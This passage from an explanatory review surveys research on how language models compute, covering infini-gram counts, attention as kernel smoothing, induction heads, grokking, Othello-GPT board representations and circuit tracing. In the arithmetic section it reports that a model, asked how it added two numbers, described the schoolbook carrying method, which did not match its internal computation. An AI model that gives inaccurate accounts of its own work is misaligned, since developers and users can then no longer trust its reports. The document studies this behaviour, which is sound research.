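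*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) extends n-gram counting to five trillion tokens and removes the limit on n. A table of five-token counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer sequences would need far more. Infini-gram instead stores the text and a list of every position in it, sorted by the text that starts at each position. All occurrences of a sequence are then next to each other in the list, so a program only has to find the first and last to count them. This takes under 20 milliseconds on average for a sequence of any length.

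One language model predicts the next token by finding the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in its training data and using what followed it there. Its training data was 360 billion tokens of text, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test. On human-written documents, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-gram model built from the same text. When the ending it matched was at least 15 tokens long, it did so in over 75% of cases.

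A model based on counts at this scale is good at completing a name or phrase that has already begun. Given "educated at Tr", for example, it can supply "inity College". It is poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually depends on facts mentioned further back in the text or in different words.

A large network doesn't capture everything in the counts either. Liu, Min and colleagues mixed the two kinds of prediction, P = λP_count + (1 − λ)P_neural, and chose the weights on separate validation text. The perplexity of Llama-2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, fell from 4.65 to 3.95. Llama's training text differed from the text used for the counts, so some of the gain may reflect extra data. GPT-J is a fairer test because its developers trained it on the same collection that supplied the counts, and its perplexity still fell from 6.51 to 5.85.

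The mixture did not generate better text, though. In early trials the counting model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. A rare bad prediction has little effect on an average over a whole test set, but in generated text everything after it builds on the mistake.

### How far n-gram rules describe a transformer

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares transformers' predictions with those of n-gram rules. Nguyen trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, then built the rules from counts of the same text. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or treats it as a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts every token that followed "the … dog" in the training text, with any word in the gap. These options give 378 rules. The table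 shows how often a rule's top choice for the next token was the same as the transformer's.

| Rule | Children's stories (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token only | 30.0 | 24.3 |
| Longest match of up to seven tokens | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Closest exact match of any length up to seven | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Closest of all 378 rules | 78.9 | 67.7 |

For the last row, Nguyen picked the closest rule separately for each prediction, after seeing the transformer's output. Only the first two rows describe models that could predict anything on their own, so the last row doesn't show that language models are mostly n-gram models, though people often cite it as evidence of this. Nguyen says explicitly that the rules describe the predictions without explaining them, because the method doesn't determine in advance which rule will fit.

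Even the closest rule had a different top choice from the network in about a fifth of the predictions on the stories and a third on Wikipedia. Some of this disagreement is noise. When Nguyen trained the same network five times with the data in a different order, the predictions that rules described badly tended to be those that also differed from run to run. Some of it must come from text more than seven tokens back, which no rule could use. The rules also exclude in-context learning by design, since they use only counts from the training data. Nguyen thinks that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics clearly takes more than such rules.

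Larger models matched the rules at least as closely as smaller ones. On Wikipedia, going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the share of correct next tokens from 50.0% to 54.9%, while the match with the closest rule (on a slightly different measure) rose from 63.8% to 65.0%. Perhaps much of the larger model's gain comes from better selecting which part of the context matters, which Nguyen's method does not explain.

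In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoided the problem of choosing rules afterwards. They fitted a linear regression to each of more than 1,400 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each regression used three measures to predict the log-probability the model gave a word: how common the word is, its five-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Early in training, these measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation across models. Their share then fell, most in the largest models, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below half.

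A formula with four constants explains at least half of the word-by-word behaviour of a network with billions of parameters. The abilities people care about seem to depend on the behaviour it doesn't explain. The largest models began to pull ahead on standard tests during the same late phase when the formula fitted them less well. This is only a correlation, and the regression leaves out longer sequences and more refined measures of meaning.

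Methods based on counts outperformed transformers in one artificial setting. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained transformers on made-up languages in which the next symbol depends only on the last few, with arbitrary probabilities for each context. In such a language, knowing what follows one context gives no information about what follows any other, so a network gains nothing from treating similar contexts alike.

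Engineers have started to put n-gram tables back into large models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a module called Engram to a transformer. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up a stored vector, which the network then scales according to the wider context. With total parameters and computation held fixed, the model had the lowest loss when about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that are idle for any given token were moved into the table, and moving much more made it worse.

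When the team switched off the table in a finished model, its scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to 29–44% of their former level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. The model had never run without the table during training, so the fall overstates how much such a model needs one. Surprisingly, adding the table raised scores more on a set of reasoning tasks (5.0 points) than on a broad test of knowledge (3.4 points). Cheng and colleagues think the early layers of an ordinary transformer use much of their computation to recognise fixed phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and that the table frees them for other work. *NGM* (2026) lists several other recent models with similar tables, and introduces an n-gram memory built from a model's existing token vectors without further training.

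### Attention and kernel smoothing

The central operation of a transformer also has an older statistical relative. In 1964, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a way to estimate an unknown function from examples. Given inputs x₁, …, x_n with known outputs y₁, …, y_n, the estimate for a new input x₀ is an average of the known outputs, in which examples similar to x₀ count for more:

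ŷ(x₀) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

K, called the kernel, measures similarity. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a section of an online textbook, gives a small example in which input 2 has output 10, input 5 has output 20, and K is e raised to minus the squared distance. For a new input of 4, the kernel values are e⁻⁴ and e⁻¹. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the estimate is about 19.5.

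Attention applies the same formula to the vectors of the tokens in a text. For position t, one attention head computes

zₜ = Σᵢ (W_V xᵢ) exp(W_Q xₜ · W_K xᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(W_Q xₜ · W_K xⱼ / √d)

where the sums run over the positions up to t, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices of parameters. The exponential plays the part of the kernel and W_V xᵢ the part of the known output. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the comparison in a set of online notes from 2023, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, and later found that others had published it in 2019. He thinks "attention" is a badly misleading name for a weighted average that gives every earlier position some weight.

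Transformers also differ from the Nadaraya-Watson smoother in important ways. The statistician chooses the smoother's kernel, whereas training sets both the matrices that define similarity in a transformer and the vectors being compared. The smoother keeps its data and averages over them, while a transformer averages over its input text and is influenced by its training text only through the parameters. A transformer also has dozens of layers, each with many heads that use different matrices, and small neural networks between the layers. Later layers therefore compare vectors that earlier ones have altered.

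Learned kernels are also much harder to interpret. Shalizi shows that multiplying both W_Q and W_K by the same rotation matrix leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single entry of either matrix has no meaning of its own.

A language model is also a Markov model, a class that includes n-gram models, because its next token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text. But that stretch may be many thousands of tokens long, far too long for a table of counts. Shalizi describes how a network handles unfamiliar contexts as a complicated form of smoothing that nobody explicitly designed. But he also writes that people worked on kernel methods and Markov models for decades and, as far as he knows, never achieved results close to those of language models.

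He does point to a limit of the design. Take a sequence of zeros and ones in which ones always come in blocks of even length. A predictor needs to remember only whether the current block of ones has an odd or even length so far, which takes a single bit. A model with a fixed window cannot carry that bit from one step to the next and must recompute it from the visible text, which fails when a block is longer than the window. A chatbot can partly get round this by writing intermediate results into its output, where later steps can use them.

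### Learning from examples in the input

A stack of learned smoothers can also do in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous, but a table of counts from the training text cannot. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured this ability as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. A more negative number means the model gains more from the text in between.

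They traced much of the ability to a mechanism called an induction head, which needs two layers of attention. For example, a text might contain an invented name in the sentence "Zarvin Klee arrived late", and then "Zarvin" again some lines later. For simplicity, each word here counts as one token.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at "Klee" now includes the fact that "Zarvin" came before.
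2. At the second "Zarvin", a head in a later layer compares this token with what the earlier head stored at each position. The match is at "Klee", so "Klee" gets most of the weight.
3. The same head copies "Klee" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

If A was followed by B earlier in the text, B is likely after the next A. This rule works for names that appear nowhere in the training data. One layer of attention isn't enough, because the second head has to search for information that only the first head adds.

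Induction heads form quite suddenly during training, and Olsson and colleagues found that the in-context learning score improved sharply at the same time. They also showed that removing the heads damaged this ability in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Later work has supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the induction heads in three models that were learning artificial token sequences from their input. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that training on longer contexts delays the appearance of induction heads.

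The copying rule is as simple as any n-gram model. A programmer could write it in a few lines, and older speech recognisers had a version that raised the probability of recently used words. But nobody wrote the rule into the transformer. Training on next-token prediction produced it because repeated names and phrases are common in text.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg, Dimitris Tsipras and two co-authors tested whether a transformer can learn a numerical relationship from examples, which copying can't explain. They trained one from scratch on sequences of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, where each x was a list of 20 random numbers and f was a linear function with random weights. Each sequence used a new function, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. On functions not seen in training, it was nearly as accurate as least squares,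 the standard method for this problem, and its error approached zero after about 20 examples, the number needed to determine 20 unknown weights. Transformers trained in the same way on small decision trees and small neural networks matched or beat methods designed for those problems.

Attention and regression may be directly connected. To fit a linear function, one can start with all weights at zero and take a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. After that step, the prediction for x₀ is proportional to Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x₀), a sum of known outputs weighted by similarity. Attention without the exponential can compute this sum exactly. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that each layer of a transformer simplified in this way could perform such a step, and that small transformers of this kind, once trained, had parameters very similar to those that perform it.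 It is less certain whether language models do anything similar.

In the experiment with linear functions, a network used an enormous amount of computation to match a simple method on the problem for which that method is best. The network was also trained specifically for this ability. The result is evidence that a network with fixed parameters can carry out a general learning procedure, but it doesn't show that training on text will produce such a procedure.

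### Is it Bayesian inference?

A network trained on many linear functions could do well on a new sequence by recognising the most similar function it has seen. Allan Raventós and colleagues distinguished this from real regression in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They varied the number of different functions in training from two to about a million and compared the network with two ideal methods. Both methods start from a prior, which is how likely each function is before any data arrive, and update it on the examples by Bayes' rule.

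The first method assumes that only the training functions exist. Its estimate of the weights is

ŵ = Σₘ wₘ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²) / Σₘ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²)

where wₘ are the weights of training function m, Eₘ is its total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is once again an average weighted by similarity. The second method assumes that the weights could be anything, with small values more likely than large ones. It amounts to ridge regression, which picks the w that minimises the squared error plus σ² times the sum of the squared weights.

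With few training functions, the network behaved like the first method and did badly on new functions. Somewhere above 10,000 functions, it began to match ridge regression, even though it had still seen only a finite list. In that sense it went beyond its training prior. A perfect Bayesian who knew the list would have kept using the first method and scored slightly better on the training functions.

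A more recent paper, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), by Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, partly restores the Bayesian account by applying it to the choice between the two methods. It treats them as competing hypotheses and assumes that training trades off how well each one fits the data against how complex it is. A long list of functions is complex, so the general rule comes first, and the list replaces it only if training continues long enough, which takes longer for longer lists. With a handful of fitted constants, this model closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training in three kinds of task. The explanation resembles Rissanen's trade-off between the length of a model and the length of the data encoded with it.

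*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, from late 2025, reports that small transformers trained on one family of problems with a known exact Bayesian answer come within a tiny fraction of a bit of that answer. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found that large language models fail one test of Bayesian inference, which uses sequences such as coin flips. If a Bayesian forecaster extends such a sequence by sampling from its own predictions, its forecasts should on average stay the same, but the language models' forecasts drifted. Bayesian inference is therefore a loose description at best of what models trained on general text do.

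### Small tables

In-context learning now competes with older statistical methods on small tables of data, where those methods have traditionally had the advantage. Gradient-boosted trees have long been the standard choice for such tables. They add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Boosted trees are not simple models in the sense used here, because hundreds of trees are too many for a person to read, but they need no pretraining and are quick to fit.

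In January 2025, Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues presented TabPFN in *Nature*, a transformer trained on more than a hundred million artificial tables that a program generated from random networks of cause and effect. To use it on a real table, the user enters the complete rows together with the rows that need predictions, and the network predicts the missing values without changing its parameters. On 29 classification tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, its normalised score averaged 0.939, where 1 stands for the best method on each table and 0 for the worst. CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, scored 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. A version of TabPFN released in November 2025 raised the limit to 50,000 rows.

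TabPFN is an odd case for the distinction between simple and large models. Its designers chose a prior, as a Bayesian statistician would, but they wrote it as a program that generates tables and trained a network to do the inference. They built it to work on real tables, so that ability was not unforeseen. But it shows that a neural network can generalise from a few hundred rows, a task on which people had long expected such networks to do worse than other methods.

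### Why large models don't overfit as expected

That expectation came from the textbook account of overfitting. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in its data, while one with too many also fits the noise in its sample and so does badly on new cases. The error on new cases should therefore fall and then rise as parameters are added, and a model with more parameters than data points should predict very poorly.

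Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues challenged this account in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They randomly relabelled 50,000 small photographs from ten categories. Standard image networks still learned to reproduce every label, which they could do only by memorising them, and did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified well over 80% of new photographs correctly, so their number of parameters evidently didn't determine whether they would generalise.

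Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a second anomaly in 2019 and named it double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first follows the textbook curve, falling and then rising to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. The error then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found the same pattern in modern image networks and in transformers for translation.

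Ordinary linear regression also has such a peak, and here it can be calculated. Suppose there are 100 data points with independent, normally distributed inputs. When there are more coefficients than data points, many settings fit the data perfectly, and the calculation uses the one with the smallest coefficients. For a model with p coefficients, the average error caused by noise, in multiples of the noise variance, is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99 and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

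| Coefficients | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With about 100 coefficients, very few fits pass through every noisy point, and they need very large coefficients. With 1,000, many fits do, and the one with the smallest coefficients is much less extreme. But small coefficients also understate real effects, which adds to the error from noise, so the largest model isn't always the best.

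Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that simple models also show these supposed anomalies, and that theory from before the deep-learning boom accounts for them. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted with a penalty that is larger for higher powers. It can fit pure noise, but when the data follow a smooth curve, it finds that curve. Wilson calls this a soft preference, meaning that the model can represent nearly anything but favours simple solutions when they fit the data.

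The theory he has in mind limits the error of a model by the length of its description. Suppose that a trained model can be written in C bits, in a code fixed before anyone saw the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. For Zhang's random labels, the model has to contain the list of labels, which takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. The square root then exceeds 1, so the formula correctly guarantees nothing. If the true labels allowed a 5,000-bit rule, its error on new photographs would, with 99% confidence, exceed its training error by at most 19 percentage points.

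The formula only helps if large trained networks have short descriptions, and for a long time nobody could show this for models of useful size. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues obtained the first meaningful limits for language models by compressing them heavily. Such limits apply to an existing model and to new cases of the same kind as its training data. They help explain why training can find general rules, but they can't be used to predict which rules it will find.

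Wilson argues that large networks resist overfitting for the same reasons as a polynomial with a suitable penalty, so this popular contrast with simple models does not hold. He does see two differences, which are that networks learn representations, meaning they learn which features of the data to compare, and that a single design can handle an unusually wide range of problems, including those it learns in context. Attention also differs from classical kernel smoothing because it learns which features to compare.

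### Predicting individual lives

Large models offer little advantage over a simple model when the data contain few patterns that the simple model misses. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the best-known example, a competition using data on more than 4,000 American families followed since the birth of a child. The data included nearly 13,000 variables. 160 teams, many using machine-learning methods, predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

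The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. A regression with four variables that a social scientist picked did almost as well. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

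The competition took place before today's language models, and 4,000 families is a small sample for 13,000 variables. More data can change the outcome. In 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a transformer on Danish registers that recorded the jobs, incomes and medical diagnoses of millions of people day by day. It was better than logistic regression and several other methods at predicting which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years. But when Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families for a 2024 study, they found that some outcomes depended on events that the survey had not recorded or that happened after its last round. No method can recover those events from the survey data.

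## Studies of what trained models compute inside

A network that adds correctly may rely on stored answers, on shortcuts that work for most sums, or on a procedure that works for all of them. To tell these apart, researchers examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. To look for verb tense, for example, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the network and saves an activation vector h for each. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense.

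*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes two problems with probes. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, or memorise the labels, instead of detecting something the network has already computed. Researchers guard against this with simple probes and with control tasks, which measure how well the same probe learns labels unrelated to the network. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that information can be present in the activations without affecting the output.

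Researchers can change a network's activations to test whether they affect its output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations at one place in the network. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the activations at that place with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the network uses what those activations contain to choose the city. In steering, another method, the researcher adds a multiple α of a chosen direction v to an activation h, which becomes h + αv.

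Information that can be read from a model's activations may not be what the model uses for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and set it four kinds of task on each. With a passage in Spanish, they could read the word "Spanish" from the activations in all four. They then replaced the component for Spanish with the one for French. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Bonjour" when asked for the local word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The swap affected only the first two kinds of task, so the model must have used some other representation of the language for the other two.

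### From a table to a procedure

Researchers have watched very small networks replace memorised answers with a procedure. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. Each network trained on half of a table and had to fill in the rest. One network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

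Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned in a 2023 paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their transformer had a single layer and added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had learned to treat each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and to add the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

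cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

An ordinary clock adds modulo 12, and each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8, take the angles 210° and 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities then give

cos(x + y) = (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0

sin(x + y) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 7 + 8 = 15 does leave 3.

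To turn this angle into an answer, the network gives every candidate a score of cos(x + y − z), where z is the candidate's angle. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, while its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. On one clock with 113 numbers, the right answer would beat its neighbours by less than 0.002. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five clocks that run at different speeds. In the 12-hour example, adding a second clock that moves 150° per number gives 3 a total score of 2, while the next best candidates get 1.

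The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of such cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies from the activations ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm. Nanda and colleagues also found that the procedure developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped late, as training removed the memorised answers. The training penalised large parameters, which discourages storing a long list of answers, much as Rissanen's description length does.

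Perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which procedure a network uses. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported later in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that similar networks with small design changes solve the same sums by a different geometric method. How often large models learn in this way is also uncertain, because these small networks, unlike large models, were trained thousands of times on one short table and nothing else.

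### A board inside a network trained on moves

A network can also learn to track something that is not recorded in its training data. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million games that a program had played by choosing legal moves at random. The lists give the square of each new disc but not the colours, the captures or the layout of the board.

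The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. It could not have done this by memorising games. When Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of the possible games, its predictions on those games were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A small neural network probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained transformer. A linear probe on the trained model was wrong about 20% of squares.

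To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 when they left the activations unchanged. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network was not just switching to a similar game it had seen in training.

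In 2023, Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why linear probes had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, which changes every turn, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right about 99% of the time, and simple edits along the directions they identified changed the network's predictions at least as well as the original method. Adam Karvonen later found a similar representation of the board in a model trained on written records of chess games. The model's activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, presumably because strong and weak players tend to make different moves.

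*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, published in 2024 by a group that included Karvonen and Can Rager, examined how Othello-GPT computes its board and raised doubts about how orderly the process is. The network seems to use many narrow rules, many of which apply only to a few particular squares and depend on which moves came before, whereas a programmer would write one rule for captures and apply it in eight directions from any square. The network has an internal world model, meaning a representation that tracks the state of the game, but it updates that model with a collection of shortcuts. The result also depends on the training data. A version trained on about 140,000 games between human players predicted an illegal move about 5% of the time, and its board was harder to read.

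### Good predictions from a wrong map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found networks that predict very well without a coherent internal model of what they predict. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformer trained on shortest routes nearly always proposed legal turns, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations with over 90% accuracy. By the standards of much earlier work, these results would show that the transformer had learned the street map.

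They then used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either one. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test in only about a tenth of cases. When the team reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets.

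The errors mattered when Vafa and colleagues forced the network to take detours. With detours at about 1% of turns, the share of journeys it completed with legal turns fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random walks through the city did much better, probably because its training had included recovering from unusual positions. The team also ran their tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, and the one trained on random games did well while the one trained on human games did badly.

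A model can predict well with a bad map because many different situations allow the same next step. In a city laid out as a grid, a driver can usually turn left, turn right or go straight on, so a model that mixes up two intersections often predicts just as well. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example, a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, every column remains open for at least the first 1,000 moves. A program that always allows all seven columns makes no mistakes in that time, even though it keeps no record of the discs. Distinguishing two situations lowers a network's loss only where the difference changes what comes next in the training data.

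In a 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa's group trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted future positions almost perfectly. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a few examples to predict this force. Its predictions were poor, and when they searched for a simple formula to describe them, they found a different, physically meaningless one for each sample of solar systems.

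The experiment shows only that the network didn't use Newton's law when it had to learn something new from a few examples, which is when the law would have been most useful. It doesn't show that the network failed at its original task, or that its activations contained no trace of the force. The original training didn't require the force, because the simulated planets move along ellipses and a model can predict where they will go by continuing the curve, as Kepler could before Newton was born.

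The 2025 study found a similar result in Othello, where models fine-tuned to draw the whole board often drew incorrect boards that had the same legal next moves as the correct ones. This is compatible with Li's findings, because intervening on the board representation tests whether it affects the next move, while fine-tuning tests what the network can use to learn a new task. Some abilities that nobody trained for should therefore appear readily, because they need the same distinctions as the original task, while others that people would consider closely related to that task will be missing.

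### Tracing single answers in a large model

Researchers can sometimes trace how a large model arrived at one answer, but they can't yet recover a complete procedure like the one Nanda and colleagues found for addition modulo 113. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units in such a network typically respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has about 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or the last digit of a number. For each prompt, the team drew a diagram of how the active features affected one another, then tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

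The researchers prompted the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time. A model trained to predict one token at a time had learned to prepare for a word several tokens ahead, which helps prediction because rhymes constrain the words before them.

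The model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The digit path resembles the table of 100 single-digit sums that a child learns, but the two paths combined are neither a table of all the answers nor the carrying method taught in school. Some of the same features were active in text that wasn't about arithmetic, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal from its volume number.

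When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as evidence that a model's description of its method may have little to do with what it did. Developers therefore can't rely on asking a model how it works.

Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. With the substitute parts in place, the model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

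Independent groups have studied addition in other models, and their results partly differ. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Llama 3 combines many simple heuristics, such as a unit that responds when the result falls within a certain range. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix whose turns repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they argued that the models add by rotation, as Nanda's small network does. A path that computes the last digit needs a representation of numbers that repeats every 10, so these accounts may describe parts of the same mechanism. None of the groups found that a model had simply stored the sums.

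### Directions for left, right, above and below

Several teams have looked for representations of physical space. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. The team also tested whether adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gives a vector that points the same way as the one for "diagonally above and to the right".

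The sum closely matches the measured vector only along a few main directions of the activations. After the team projected everything onto those directions, the two were 6° apart on average across the four diagonals. In the full activations, they were 67° apart. There, the sum accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the measured vector, so this geometry is a small part of how the model represents these phrases.

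Tehenan and colleagues intervened by adding one of the directions just before the model had to say where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 cases, or 74%. It always matched for "above", "below" and "left", but matched 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, though this doesn't explain why the single word "behind" was the hardest to steer.

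The successes may only show that the added vector made a particular word more likely, since the model had to name the same relation that the researchers had added. The Othello experiments avoid this problem because changing one disc changes which other squares are legal moves. A comparable test would move the cup and then ask a question whose answer depends on its new position, such as what is now underneath it. The study tested only one model, and the team leaves open how far the results apply to others.

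### Unspoken steps in recent models

Gurnee's team at Anthropic used a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to look for intermediate steps that a model computes but does not write. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. For every layer ℓ, the team computed the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is an activation vector at that layer and h_final is the vector in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average runs over positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose words, gives a score for each token in its vocabulary. The highest scores belong to the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

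One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it has a high score in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that values of 3.0 and 0.2, for example, would become 0.2 and 3.0, and left everything else the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with one unstated step, such swaps produced the right answer for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

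To check whether the spider direction simply contains some of the answer "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept worked best at an earlier point than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. A similar order appeared when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end.

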